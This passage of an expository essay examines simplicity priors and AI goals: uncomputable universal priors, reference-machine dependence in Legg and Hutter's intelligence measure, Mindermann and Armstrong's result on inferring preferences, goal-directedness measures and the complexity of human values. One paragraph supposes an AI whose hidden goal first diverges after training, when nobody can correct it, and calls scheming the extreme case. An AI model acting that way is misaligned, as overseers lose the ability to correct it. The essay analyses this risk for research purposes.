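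The universal prior is also uncomputable, so an actual predictor has to use a computable approximation. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam described a way to build a sequence that defeats any given predictor of this kind. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of the one to which the predictor gives the higher probability. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor gets every bit wrong. If the predictor had given the sequence any weight, this would violate the bound on mistakes, so the predictor must have given the sequence no weight.

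Two approximations of the universal prior can give zero weight to different sequences, so nothing guarantees that they will ever agree. The same stream of data may even drive them towards total disagreement. Defenders of the universal prior can answer the worry about the choice of machine by saying that all universal priors converge, or the worry about uncomputability by pointing to approximations, but they can't do both, because the approximations may not converge. Requiring all approximations to rule out the same sequences would force them to converge, but it would also build in the kind of assumptions about the world that a universal prior was meant to avoid. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg examined whether Solomonoff's theory escapes Putnam's argument and concluded that it doesn't. Any AI system that somebody builds is computable, so the convergence guarantee doesn't apply to it.

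### No true goals

The defence of the universal prior in prediction depends on there being a true program that the data can identify. Carlsmith points out that goals have no equivalent. One explanation of why training might favour simple functions is that real-world patterns tend to be simple, so a learner that prefers simple functions predicts better. But unless some form of moral realism is true, there is no "true goal" that a system could model more accurately by preferring simple candidates. Carlsmith compares a training process that favours simple goals to a person who thinks there are no moral facts but still prefers a simple morality, because simple theories tend to succeed in fields where there are facts.

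A physicist with a simple but false theory of falling bodies will eventually drop something and see it land earlier or later than the theory predicts. But an agent that wants to maximise the amount of hydrogen can learn everything about hydrogen without observing anything that counts against wanting more of it.

Carlsmith also warns against defining "simple" as "probable". Suppose that each of a town's thousand inhabitants is equally likely to be the murderer. "The murderer is a man" is then more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", and one can call it simpler for that reason alone. Occam's razor adds something only if the measure of simplicity is independent of the probabilities. The same problem arises with machines, because the mixing construction lets one start with almost any set of probabilities and then choose a machine that turns them into description lengths.

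Training can partly play the role that data play in prediction. It changes or discards systems that behave badly, which in effect removes weight from the goals behind the bad behaviour. If an AI trained to collect gold coins wanted only hydrogen and openly pursued it, it would score badly and training would change it. Carlsmith doubts predictions that training will find the simplest possible long-term goal, whether or not that goal is related to what the training rewarded.

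Training compares goals only through the behaviour they lead to, so if two goals produce the same behaviour throughout training, the ratio of their weights does not change. Suppose the intended goal is 20 bits shorter than a rival on one machine and 20 bits longer on another. After any amount of training on which the goals agree, the first machine still gives odds of about a million to one for the intended goal, and the second gives the same odds against it. This would be harmless in sequence prediction, because when two programs disagree, the next bit shows which was right. With goals, the first disagreement may come after training has ended, when nobody is in a position to correct the AI, and scheming is the extreme case of this.

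### Measuring intelligence with a simplicity prior

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter built a universal prior into a definition of intelligence, and it shows what the constant can do once an agent has to act. In their framework an agent sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and rewards. The rewards are numbers between 0 and 1, and their total over the agent's whole life is at most one. Write $V_\mu^\pi$ for the total reward that an agent π can expect in environment μ. The agent's intelligence is

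$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where E is the set of all computable environments with bounded rewards. The formula averages an agent's success over every such environment and counts simple environments most.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence also puts weights on goals, because they treat the goal as implicit in the environment, which includes the reward. "Chess, with a reward for winning" and "chess, with a reward for losing" are therefore two environments with their own complexities. The agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in, so to score highly it must work out from the rewards what earns them. There is a fact here that the data can reveal, unlike in the case of an AI's final goal.

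The definition ranks some simple cases sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is just one fairly complex environment. A crude learner scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in a great many environments. It keeps a table of which action led to the most reward after each observation, and tries a random action 10% of the time. This learner fails at a game with a playground slide, where resting at the bottom always gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives sixteen times as much as resting. An agent that looks two steps ahead climbs the slide to get the larger reward. AIXI, which weighs every possible environment and every future, has the highest score by construction.

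Legg and Hutter concede that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines are simple, and they report that the order of their toy agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine.

### Machines on which doing nothing is almost optimal

Eight years later Leike and Hutter showed how much depends on that restriction to natural choices. Their results concern AIXI, which has no invariance theorem like the one for K. They first build a universal machine on which every way of behaving is equally good for an AIXI that cares only about its first m steps. The machine reads m extra random bits and uses them to scramble the agent's first m actions before passing them to the environment. To the agent, its actions have no influence on what it sees in those steps, so it has no reason to prefer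 one to another. This machine is plainly odd, because its shortest program has more than m bits.

The second construction, the dogmatic prior, is harder to dismiss. It takes any computable policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Leike and Hutter call the zero-reward state hell. They mix this environment with an ordinary universal prior in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. With that value, the agent believes with a probability of about 99% that deviating leads to hell, so its expected reward from deviating is less than 0.01. As long as the expected reward from following π is higher than that, following π is the only optimal choice.

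Experience doesn't lower the probability the agent gives to hell, because the two environments look identical as long as it follows π. The agent would have to deviate from π to find out which one it is in, and it never does. Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to this lack of exploration. For example, if π correctly predicts every third bit of a sequence and misses the others, an AIXI with the matching prior gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. With a horizon of one step, the threat of hell doesn't affect AIXI's choices, and it predicts well again.

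Several conclusions about the intelligence measure follow:

- For any reference machine, some other machine yields an AIXI whose score on the first machine's measure is arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.
- Given any particular AIXI, one can choose a measure on which it scores almost zero while some other agents score almost one. It is enough to put 99.9% of the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to permanent maximum reward.
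- Every computable policy, "do nothing" included, comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some measure.

Leike and Hutter call the measure entirely subjective. They also show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This holds because, for any policy and any rival that acts differently, some environment gives the policy more reward than the rival.

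Each result shows that a bad machine exists, chosen for the purpose, not that a typical machine is this bad. But the constructions for simple policies need only fairly short interpreters. Leike and Hutter calculate that, on an ordinary machine, an interpreter for the dogmatic machine needs little more than a description of the ordinary machine, of ε and of the policy π, and "do nothing" is a very short π. On the dogmatic machine, an interpreter for the ordinary machine takes seven bits when ε is 0.01. So a rule that accepts only machines with short interpreters for one another would not by itself exclude a machine that makes AIXI do nothing.

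Agents can recover some objectivity by exploring more. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that an agent using Thompson sampling eventually does as well as the optimal policy in any environment of the class it considers. Such an agent repeatedly draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent can meet this guarantee by walking into a trap where little reward is attainable, because it only has to approach the best that is still attainable. Exploring thoroughly enough may also require actions that the agent expects to be disastrous. Such guarantees presuppose a reward signal that measures how well the agent is doing. A system whose final goal is already fixed and hidden gets no such signal about whether the goal is the one its makers wanted.

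### The search for a natural machine

One could avoid all this by showing that some machines are natural and the rest are not. Müller tried to do this in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, reasoning that an unnatural machine should be hard to imitate. When a universal machine is fed random bits, there is some probability that they begin with an interpreter for another machine. When they do, the process moves to that machine, which is fed random bits in turn, and so on. If the share of time spent on each machine converged, those shares would give every machine a probability without anyone choosing a starting machine, and W's would presumably be very low.

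Müller proved that no such stationary distribution exists on the set of all universal machines. He also argued that the failure has a physical interpretation, which suggests that every other attempt to remove the constants must fail too. Restricting the process to a smaller class of machines removes some of the dependence on the choice of machine in some situations, but the choice of class then needs its own justification.

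If we swap every 0 and 1 in the output of U, the new machine is as good as the old one, and the theory of computation gives no reason to prefer either. The same holds for any computable way of shuffling the outputs. One such shuffle puts a complete account of human values in the place of "0", so the account becomes as simple as "0" was. People would call that shuffle complicated, but that judgment also depends on which machine they use to measure complexity.

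Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the size of the reference machine, measured by its number of states and symbols. This rules out the one-bit machine. A Turing machine with ten states and ten symbols has 100 entries in its table of instructions, and each entry needs fewer than eight bits, so the whole table holds fewer than 800 bits, too few for 8,000 bits of human values. But a goal of a few hundred bits might fit, and counting states and symbols is only one of many ways to measure a machine's size.

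By 2009 Hutter had listed identifying natural universal machines as the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. He proposed collecting desirable properties and showing that at least one machine has all of them. More ambitiously, he hoped to find a single best machine. In 2015 Leike and Hutter wrote that no answer was in sight. They thought their examples of bad machines could at least guide the search by showing what to exclude, but that requiring a short interpreter on a trusted machine only shifts the problem to choosing the trusted machine.

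Some people think a correct encoding exists even though nobody has found it. Carlsmith calls this view simplicity realism. On this view, simplicity is objective, and programming languages, universal machines and compression methods all track it imperfectly. Some support comes from the fact that different measures of complexity often give similar results. For example, a long row of ones is simple in practically any language that anybody uses. Carlsmith grants that the view may have merit but doesn't want to assume it, and notes that the agreement could have many explanations.

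The agreement between encodings can be explained without realism. The invariance theorem implies that two measures agree about large differences in description length if each has a short interpreter for the other. People design their languages for similar tasks and can usually write an interpreter for one in another without much trouble. The agreement is therefore real, but it holds within a family of related encodings and is weakest for small differences. This matters for AI because many of the choices people worry about are between an intended goal and a near miss that might be a few dozen bits shorter or longer. The claim that a hundred-bit goal is simpler than human values is much safer, provided that the goal is simple on the machines one is prepared to take seriously and that the description of human values really is as long as estimated.

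### Does any real process pick goals in a particular encoding?

A forecast about AI would not need an ideal machine if some actual process selected goals in a particular encoding and selected short ones more often. Four candidate processes are worth testing.

**Physics** looks like the least arbitrary basis for an encoding. The known laws seem to fit into a fairly short program, and one might prefer universal machines that a person could build from a few parts. Goals in this encoding would be rules about the positions of particles, so even paperclips would need a long definition. But no known process writes random programs about particles and installs them as goals. Physical probability also doesn't generally follow description length. Carlsmith mentions a box of gas, whose molecules are far more often spread out than gathered in one corner. Spread-out states are common because there are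 so many of them, while a perfect lattice is easy to describe but practically never occurs by chance. Physics limits what any process can do, including AI training, but it doesn't make short descriptions of goals likely.

The gap of thousands of bits nearly vanishes when the goals are written in **human language**. "Make as many paperclips as possible" has 35 characters, and "do what people would want on reflection" has 39. Legg and Hutter say the best text compressors use about 1.5 bits per character of English. At that rate the sentences take about 53 and 59 bits, so the paperclip goal is only about 64 times as likely as the other. (The rate is an average over long texts, so it is a rough guide to single sentences.) The gap is this small because the reader supplies the meanings of "people" and "want".

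People do select goals for AI systems in this encoding when they write instructions, but they choose each sentence for its meaning rather than drawing it at random with a penalty for each extra word. An instruction is also only an input to the system, and its length doesn't determine whether the system ends up pursuing the goal it describes.

Of the possible encodings, the genome has the best historical claim, because evolution produced creatures with goals by changing genomes. Drives that a few mutations could create from existing ones were easier to reach than drives that needed many, which is a kind of simplicity measured in genetic changes. Selection then kept the drives that helped their owners to reproduce. Carlsmith notes that human goals bear an intelligible relation to reproductive success, which fits poorly with the idea that a selection process finds the simplest possible goal.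 He adds that "threat" probably seems a simpler concept to people than "hydrogen" because it mattered more to our ancestors. The genetic encoding depends on the cells that read the DNA and on the environment in which an animal grows up, and engineers don't use it to make AI systems. It shows that an actual process can make some goals easier to reach than others, but which goals were easier depended on the process and its history.

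**A network's parameters**, the adjustable numbers that training sets, are the only candidate on the list that an existing process uses to produce AI systems. Training starts with random parameters and changes them step by step, so the parameters have to encode whatever goal the network ends up with. Carlsmith proposes measuring an algorithm's simplicity by something like the number of parameters the network uses for it. This avoids rewriting the algorithm in an arbitrarily chosen language. It also gives a reason why simplicity might matter, since an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more free for other work that earns reward.

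A network's random initialization can also define description lengths. If a fraction p of the initial parameter settings makes the network compute a function, that function gets a length of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. Simple functions are then more likely at initialization by definition. Carlsmith makes this complaint about the Levin bound, a theoretical result that limits how probable a complex function can be under random parameters. In the summary he had seen, the codes are built from the distribution, so functions that occupy more of the parameter space get shorter codes, and the same would be true of any distribution. He thought it more substantive that researchers who measured complexity independently, with ordinary compression, still found simple functions to be more common.

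This encoding is not unique either. A network with a different layout, random start or training method is in effect a different machine, and the invariance theorem gives no useful bound on how much description lengths can differ between two such machines when a few dozen bits matter. But this encoding at least lets researchers study the choice of encoding by experiment, because they can examine the network, its starting distribution and its training procedure.

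The parameters also change their meaning during training. A network that has already learned a great deal from human writing is more like the library machine than like U. It already stores concepts that would take thousands of bits to specify from nothing, so a later adjustment may need only a few bits to refer to them. On the library machine, though, the reverse of human values also took only about 31 bits to specify.

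## Simplicity priors for inferring goals from behaviour

Goals are not true or false, but an observer can still try to infer which goal an agent has from what it does. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how to behave from the rewards it receives. The observer instead starts with the behaviour and works out which rewards would explain it. An AI might use this method to learn what people want, and people might use it to learn what an AI wants. Many goals fit any given behaviour, so the observer needs a rule for choosing among them, and an obvious candidate is to prefer goals with short descriptions.

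### Why complex goals need a penalty

Any behaviour can be described as the perfect pursuit of some goal. If a chess player leaves the queen where the opponent can take it, the goal "leave the queen on that square at move 12" turns the blunder into a success. The same method works for anything, even a falling stone, because one can write down what it does in each situation and define a goal that gives one point for doing exactly that and nothing for anything else.

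A tailored goal of this kind contains a full copy of the behaviour, so its description is long. If a player makes 40 moves in a game and has about 32 legal moves each time, writing down each move takes five bits and the whole game takes 200. The rival explanation is that the player wants to win, looks a few moves ahead and, about half of the time, plays the move this suggests. If this explanation takes 50 bits to state, each move that agrees with the suggestion adds one bit, and each move that doesn't adds about six. If 30 of the 40 moves agree, the total is 50 + 30 + 60 = 140 bits, which is less than 200. Over a hundred similar games the totals are about 9,050 and 20,000 bits, and the simplicity prior overwhelmingly favours "wants to win".

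### Planners and rewards

That calculation assumed that the player tries to win and sometimes fails. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), ask what simplicity can do without such an assumption. They split a person into two unknown parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p is the procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour, so it contains all the person's skill, bias and error. The person's policy π is what they would do in every situation, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with it if p(R) = π.

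The observer in this set-up already knows the whole policy π, so watching for longer can't help. Yet π is compatible with every reward function R, because any R can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π.

This matters because the compatible rewards can call for very different help. The regret of a course of action under a given reward function is the gap between the highest total reward attainable and the total it achieves. Whatever a course of action earns under R, it loses under −R, so its regrets under the two add up to the same amount whichever course is chosen, and one of them must be at least half of that amount. For example, if an assistant can steer a chess game to any result, and a player who wants to win values a win at 1, a draw at 0 and a loss at −1, then steering towards a win has a regret of 2 if the player actually wanted to lose. Steering towards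 a draw has a regret of 1 in either case, and no plan can guarantee a lower regret.

### The simplest explanations

Results like this usually go away once the observer prefers simple hypotheses. Mindermann and Armstrong's main finding is that this one does not. Three short recipes turn any policy into a compatible pair:

- The planner carries out π whatever reward it receives, and the reward is zero everywhere. The person has no preferences.
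- The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. The person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they did.
- The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. The person is perfectly anti-rational and dislikes everything they did.

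Mindermann and Armstrong call these pairs degenerate. To see why they are among the simplest, suppose the shortest program for the policy has 10,000 bits. Every compatible pair yields the policy when one runs its planner on its reward. If the instruction to do so takes 20 bits, no compatible pair can be shorter than 9,980 bits, because otherwise the policy would have a shorter program too. A degenerate pair consists of the policy's program and a short wrapper. If the wrapper takes 50 bits, the pair has 10,050 bits and is within 70 bits of the simplest pair, whatever that may be. In general, with a wrapper of a bits and an instruction of b bits,

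$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(\pi) + a \le K(p, R) + a + b$$

for every compatible pair (p, R).

A sensible explanation (p, R) also has an opposite, (−p, −R), that fits the behaviour equally well. Here −p flips the sign of its input and then proceeds as p does, so the two sign changes cancel. The behaviour therefore can't distinguish R from −R, and a simplicity prior gives them nearly equal weight.

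### The chess player who loses

A player who loses every game as fast as the rules allow could be perfectly rational and want to lose, or perfectly anti-rational and want to win. In the first case, the player gives a loss a high score and chooses the move with the highest expected score, while in the second, the player gives a win a high score and chooses the move with the lowest. The two explanations predict the same move in every position, and their descriptions differ by only two words. Most spectators would be sure that the player was throwing the games. Neither the moves nor the description lengths favour that view, so the spectators would be relying on their belief that people aren't anti-rational.

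Several explanations also fit the behaviour of an ordinary weak player, who looks two moves ahead and misses the third, and they differ in what would count as helping that player.

| Planner | Reward | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Looks two moves ahead, picks the best line | Winning | Better moves |
| Looks two moves ahead, picks the worst line | Losing | Worse moves |
| Plays these moves regardless | None | Nothing |
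| Picks the highest immediate reward | Making exactly these moves | Leaving the player alone |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | Not making exactly these moves | Any other moves |

Evidence from outside the games doesn't settle whether the player wants to win. The player may buy chess books and practise every evening, but an anti-rational person who wanted to lose would do the same, since both activities work against that goal.

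*Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), a version of the same work with appendices, gives an example in which someone could be reasoning sensibly towards either of two opposite goals. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which Bob can only beat if he holds the last two tens. He has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and reason from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, and both lead her to call.

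Someone who could inspect Alice's decision procedure might be able to tell whether she calls when an estimate based on the cards puts her chance of winning above one half, or when an estimate based on Bob's behaviour puts it below one half. Inspection adds evidence that her behaviour alone doesn't provide, but the observer would still have to know what each internal quantity represents.

### What the theorem leaves open

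The proof requires a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which the recipes above add at most c bits, for some c that Mindermann and Armstrong "feel is intuitively low enough". They acknowledge that other languages exist. The result would be false in a language that encodes the sensible pair as "0", much as the machine W did with human values, and makes every other pair extremely long. The result therefore depends on the encoding, although a language in which it is false has to give very simple operations long descriptions.

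The theorem shows that degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the sensible pair is far from it, but they give only informal reasons and have not proved it. A sensible pair has to contain a great deal of detail about human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and the same person may change their mind when the questions come in a different order. Finally, thousands of years of thought about rationality have not produced a simple rule for inferring people's wants from their behaviour.

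Critics reply that the sensible pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy, since human behaviour is very complex. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might represent what the person wants and then plan for it imperfectly. Every degenerate pair would then contain the sensible pair inside its copy of the policy, and would be longer by the length of its wrapper. A 50-bit wrapper would give the sensible pair odds of about $10^{15}$ to one over that degenerate pair, but the theorem treats the two as tied because it ignores differences in length smaller than c.

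This is a good objection, and it means the case against simplicity rests on the conjecture as well as on the proof. It is less effective against the reversed pair, because "pick the highest" and "pick the lowest" take about the same number of bits, and one being slightly shorter in a particular language is not evidence about the person. The objection also assumes that a brain contains something like a reward function, separate from the machinery that pursues it.

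Another objection is that the argument would undermine physics too. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and one could put the entire history of the universe into the "laws" and leave the initial conditions empty. But all compatible pairs predict the same events, so a bad split does little harm to someone who only wants predictions. It matters more to someone who wants to satisfy a person's preferences, because they have to take the reward out of the pair and act on it. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws this distinction using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of treating a thing as if it had beliefs and desires in order to predict it. Attributing preferences in order to satisfy them is a different activity, and an attribution that is good for one purpose may be poor for the other.

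Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. A penalty on running time seems to count against the pair in which the person wants exactly what they did, because the planner has to run the policy once for each legal move. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that a planner allowed to read the reward's program could detect that it is a wrapper around the policy and run the policy only once. The pair in which the person has no preferences takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but one could still divide the situations into two groups and use a different degenerate pair for each.

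### Adding assumptions about people

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" that can't be derived from behaviour alone. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They compare this to David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about what others want and where they went wrong, so they must share assumptions of this kind. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few minimal assumptions would let an AI infer the rest from data.

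Methods in use already contain such assumptions, usually in their list of possible planners. Owain Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, inferred people's tastes in restaurants from simulated walks past noodle shops, vegetarian cafés and doughnut stores. They allowed six planners, including some in which the walker gives in to a nearby doughnut store against their own long-term plans. None of the six was anti-rational, so the inference worked quite well. Even then, for some walks it was unclear whether the walker was very erratic or just naive about temptation.

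In 2024, MIT News described a method that treats people's mistakes as the result of limited planning. The researchers tested it on navigation, on guessing what someone means from verbal cues, and on predicting moves in human chess games. It matched or beat a popular alternative in all three tests, and its estimates of planning in chess agreed well with measures of the players' skill. This is good evidence that limited planning is a useful assumption about chess players. But a reversed planner with a reversed reward would predict the moves equally well, so the result doesn't refute the theorem.

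### Agents and devices

An observer may also want to know whether an object has a goal at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, treat this as a choice between two kinds of description. A device description specifies how the system responds to each input. An agent description specifies a goal and derives what the system would do to achieve it. A stone is poorly described as an agent, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since both descriptions are short. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is poorly described as a device, because that description would have to list a huge number of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is brief.

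Write x for what the system has observed and y for what it has done. Each device d and each goal u has a prior weight w, and $\pi_u$ is the behaviour of an agent that pursues u with occasional errors. The two kinds of description then give the behaviour the probabilities

$$M_d = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x), \qquad M_g = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x)$$

If the observer starts with even odds between them, Bayes' rule gives

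$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}$$

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons. Each device chose a direction based on its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, which allows about $10^{14}$ deterministic devices. The table gives the description length of each path in bits, converted from the paper's natural logarithms. A shorter description length means a better explanation.

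| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 93.0 | 43.7 | Agent |
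| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | Device, narrowly |

The path with a change of target counts as an agent's only if the observer allows agents to switch goals. Otherwise the agent description takes 132.9 bits and the device description is shorter. Listing the moves of the random path would take 200 bits, two per step, so neither kind of description captures a pattern in it.

These verdicts match common sense, but the test was easy. It included only four goals and left out anti-rational agents, even though an anti-rational agent that wanted to avoid magenta would also go straight to the magenta balloon. The goals had equal weights, so the test did not involve description lengths.

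For the general case, Orseau and colleagues suggest a universal prior, and there the choice of encoding limits how far observation can shift the odds between "agent" and "device". One of the possible device programs consists of a planner followed by a goal. If the planner takes c bits, describing an agent as a device costs at most c bits more than describing it as an agent, so the odds for "agent" can never exceed $2^c$ to one. If the machine that runs the programs has a built-in planner that they can call with two bits, the odds never exceed four to one, however purposeful the system looks. The odds for "device" are limited in a similar way, because one possible goal is "do what device d would do", though this limit rises slowly with the length of the path to allow for errors.

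A speed prior weakens the limit on how strongly behaviour can favour "agent", because it penalises the device description for the time its planning takes but does not penalise the agent description. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything might then look like an agent, and they suggest compensating by giving goals a weight of $2^{-2\ell(u)}$ instead of $2^{-\ell(u)}$, where $\ell(u)$ is the goal's length. The observed behaviour does not determine that factor of two. They present their definition of agency as relative to the observer, which seems the right way to read it.

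### When the goal is much shorter than the policy

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, has a measure that compares the length of a goal with the length of the behaviour it explains. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, set it out as

$$g(\pi) = \sup_{u, M} \Big( \min_{\pi'} K(\pi') - K(u, M) \Big)$$

Here u is a goal, and M is a universal machine that supplies a simplicity prior over environments. The minimum is over every policy π′ whose expected performance on u in those environments is at least as good as π's. The agent's score is the upper limit ("sup"), over all goals, of the bits needed to match its success at a goal minus the bits needed to state that goal. For example, if no policy shorter than 5,000 bits does as well as the agent at some 300-bit goal, the agent scores at least 4,700.

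Tailoring a goal to a policy does not raise the policy's score, because such a goal takes about as long to describe as the policy itself. A random policy scores near zero. AIXI scores infinity, presumably because no program of any length performs as well.

Because K ignores running time, a strong chess engine and a crude one may get similar scores for the goal of winning. A short program containing the rules, the goal and an instruction to search every possible continuation would play perfectly if it had enough time. No player's score for this goal can therefore be much higher than the length of the search procedure, even if every program that plays well in practice takes millions of bits.

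By the invariance theorem, a gap of 4,700 bits would remain on another machine if the interpreters took 500 bits each, but a gap of 40 might disappear. The bits needed to specify M must also be counted. Xu and Rivera describe K(u, M) as the bits needed to specify u *given* M, but if the bits for M were left out, one could always choose a machine on which a single bit specifies the tailored goal. Every complicated policy would then seem strongly goal-directed.

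Nobody can compute Kosoy's measure exactly, since it contains K twice and a search over all goals and machines. Xu and Rivera test a measure that is easier to compute, replacing short descriptions with sparse rewards, which give points in only a few places. They compare how likely two procedures are to produce a given policy. The first draws a sparse reward at random and finds a nearly optimal policy for it, and the second draws a policy at random. A trained classifier estimates the probability q that the policy came from the first procedure. The policy's goal-directedness is q/(1 − q), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

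The experiment used 10,000 small worlds, each with ten states and four actions. Classifiers could tell optimal policies from random ones to some extent, mainly because random policies more often stayed in one state forever. They did not separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones, the comparison that isolates simplicity. In worlds where actions had random effects, 10,000 random rewards led to almost as many different optimal policies, and the most common one came up one to three times, so optimal behaviour looked much like random behaviour.

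Xu and Rivera had more success with Llama 2, a language model, which they trained further on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or piece of a word) and others from only one or a few random tokens per text. A classifier could distinguish the two groups by the models' internal activations, even on problems from a different collection. But learning from few tokens is only loosely analogous to having a simple goal, so this result is little evidence of whether the models' goals were simple.

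Sparsity also depends on an encoding, because it is measured by counting states and the designer decides what a state is. A reward for being indoors covers one state on a map that only distinguishes "indoors" from "outdoors", but thousands on a map that records position to the nearest centimetre.

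## Estimates of how much information human values contain

The weight a simplicity prior gives human values depends on the length of their shortest specification, which nobody has measured. Yudkowsky and others argue it is long, while some philosophers and computer scientists think a short rule covers everything people value. The size of the human genome limits part of the length.

### The complexity-of-value thesis

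In Arbital's *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI that learns nothing more from people once it is built would need preferences containing a large amount of data to do acceptably good things. This goes beyond the claim that a very intelligent AI could want paperclips, because if "do good" took only a few more bits to specify than "make diamonds", building a good AI might be fairly easy even though bad ones were possible.

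The philosopher William Frankena listed 18 things that many cultures and people seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, friendship, freedom, novelty and a good reputation. A little more freedom often makes people a little happier, but a powerful AI that cared only about happiness would have better ways to produce it, such as making a huge number of brains and setting them all to maximum happiness. Anyone who finds that outcome lacking must value something besides happiness, so they can't shorten the list to happiness alone by treating entries such as freedom as means to it.

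Frankena's list of intrinsic goods has about 610 characters, or roughly 900 bits at 1.5 bits per character. It doesn't include how much each entry matters, but fixed weights for the 18 entries would add only 180 bits, since ten bits can set a weight to about one part in a thousand. The list also doesn't define words like "friendship", so 900 bits is the length of one description for someone who knows English, and the Kolmogorov complexity K of human values could be far larger.

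The thesis has three parts. One of them, *intrinsic complexity*, is the claim that what we value consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. Suppose someone tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. With repeated correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in the pleasure centre, then a person in a perfect simulation. Told that relationships should be real, it asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds something the AI couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones.

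*Incompressibility* is the claim that no elegant principle sums up the facts about human values, and that no simple instruction happens to lead an AI to good outcomes. Arbital contrasts this with learning about the world, which does have a simple core of preferring hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence. Evolution selected people for answering questions about fruit trees and snakes, and the same ability later let them discover general relativity. If morality has no such core, an AI that does well on three kinds of moral problem may fail on a fourth.

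*Fragility* is the claim that the value of the outcome falls quickly when the specification loses a part.

### Do human values resemble a random string?

The estimate of 8,000 bits for human values comes from Arbital's account of fragility, which supposes that an exact specification of worthwhile happiness is 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits) long. The number is illustrative rather than measured, and it covers only one of the things on Frankena's list.

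The case for incompressibility uses strings of the same length. Most 1,000-byte strings have no shorter description, so we should expect attempts to shorten a 1,000-byte specification to fail. Arbital's entry has fewer than 1 in 1,024 such strings compressing to 990 bytes, which is true but a huge overestimate. There are fewer than $2^{7921}$ programs of at most 990 bytes for the $2^{8000}$ strings of 1,000 bytes, so the share that compresses is less than

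$$\frac{2^{7921}}{2^{8000}} = 2^{-79}$$

or about one in $6 \times 10^{23}$. The number 1,024 is $2^{10}$, which would be right for a saving of ten bits instead of ten bytes.

This count applies to a string drawn at random from all strings, and few strings that people care about arise that way. A thousand characters of English take up 1,000 bytes in a plain text file and compress to about 190. The first 1,000 bytes of the binary digits of pi look random, but a short program can print them. Tables of planetary positions once filled whole books, but Johannes Kepler's three laws generate good approximations to them from a few numbers per planet.

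One could reply that the 1,000 bytes are what remains after all possible compression. That makes them impossible to shorten by definition, but it doesn't show that human values take 1,000 bytes to describe. We would still need a reason to think that the long list people produce when they describe their values is close to its shortest form.

The origin of human values is some evidence that they are complex. Natural selection gave people many separate drives, which operate without reference to the reproductive success that explains them. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, this gives us no reason to expect the things people want for their own sake to reduce to one another. One defender of this complexity thesis argues that a brain holds so much data that a neat summary of it would be as great a coincidence as air molecules lining up in a grid.

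Sceptics answer that much of the data may be irrelevant. It takes some bits to describe how easily a person becomes addicted to gambling, but a gambler might reject that trait on reflection. If people would reject most such accidental traits, the remaining values could be fairly simple. The LessWrong Wiki entry accepts that the morally relevant values might be a manageable subset of all values. The evolutionary argument makes a one-line summary of human values unlikely, but it gives no reason to prefer an estimate of 8,000 bits to one of 500 or five million.

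### How much a small error costs

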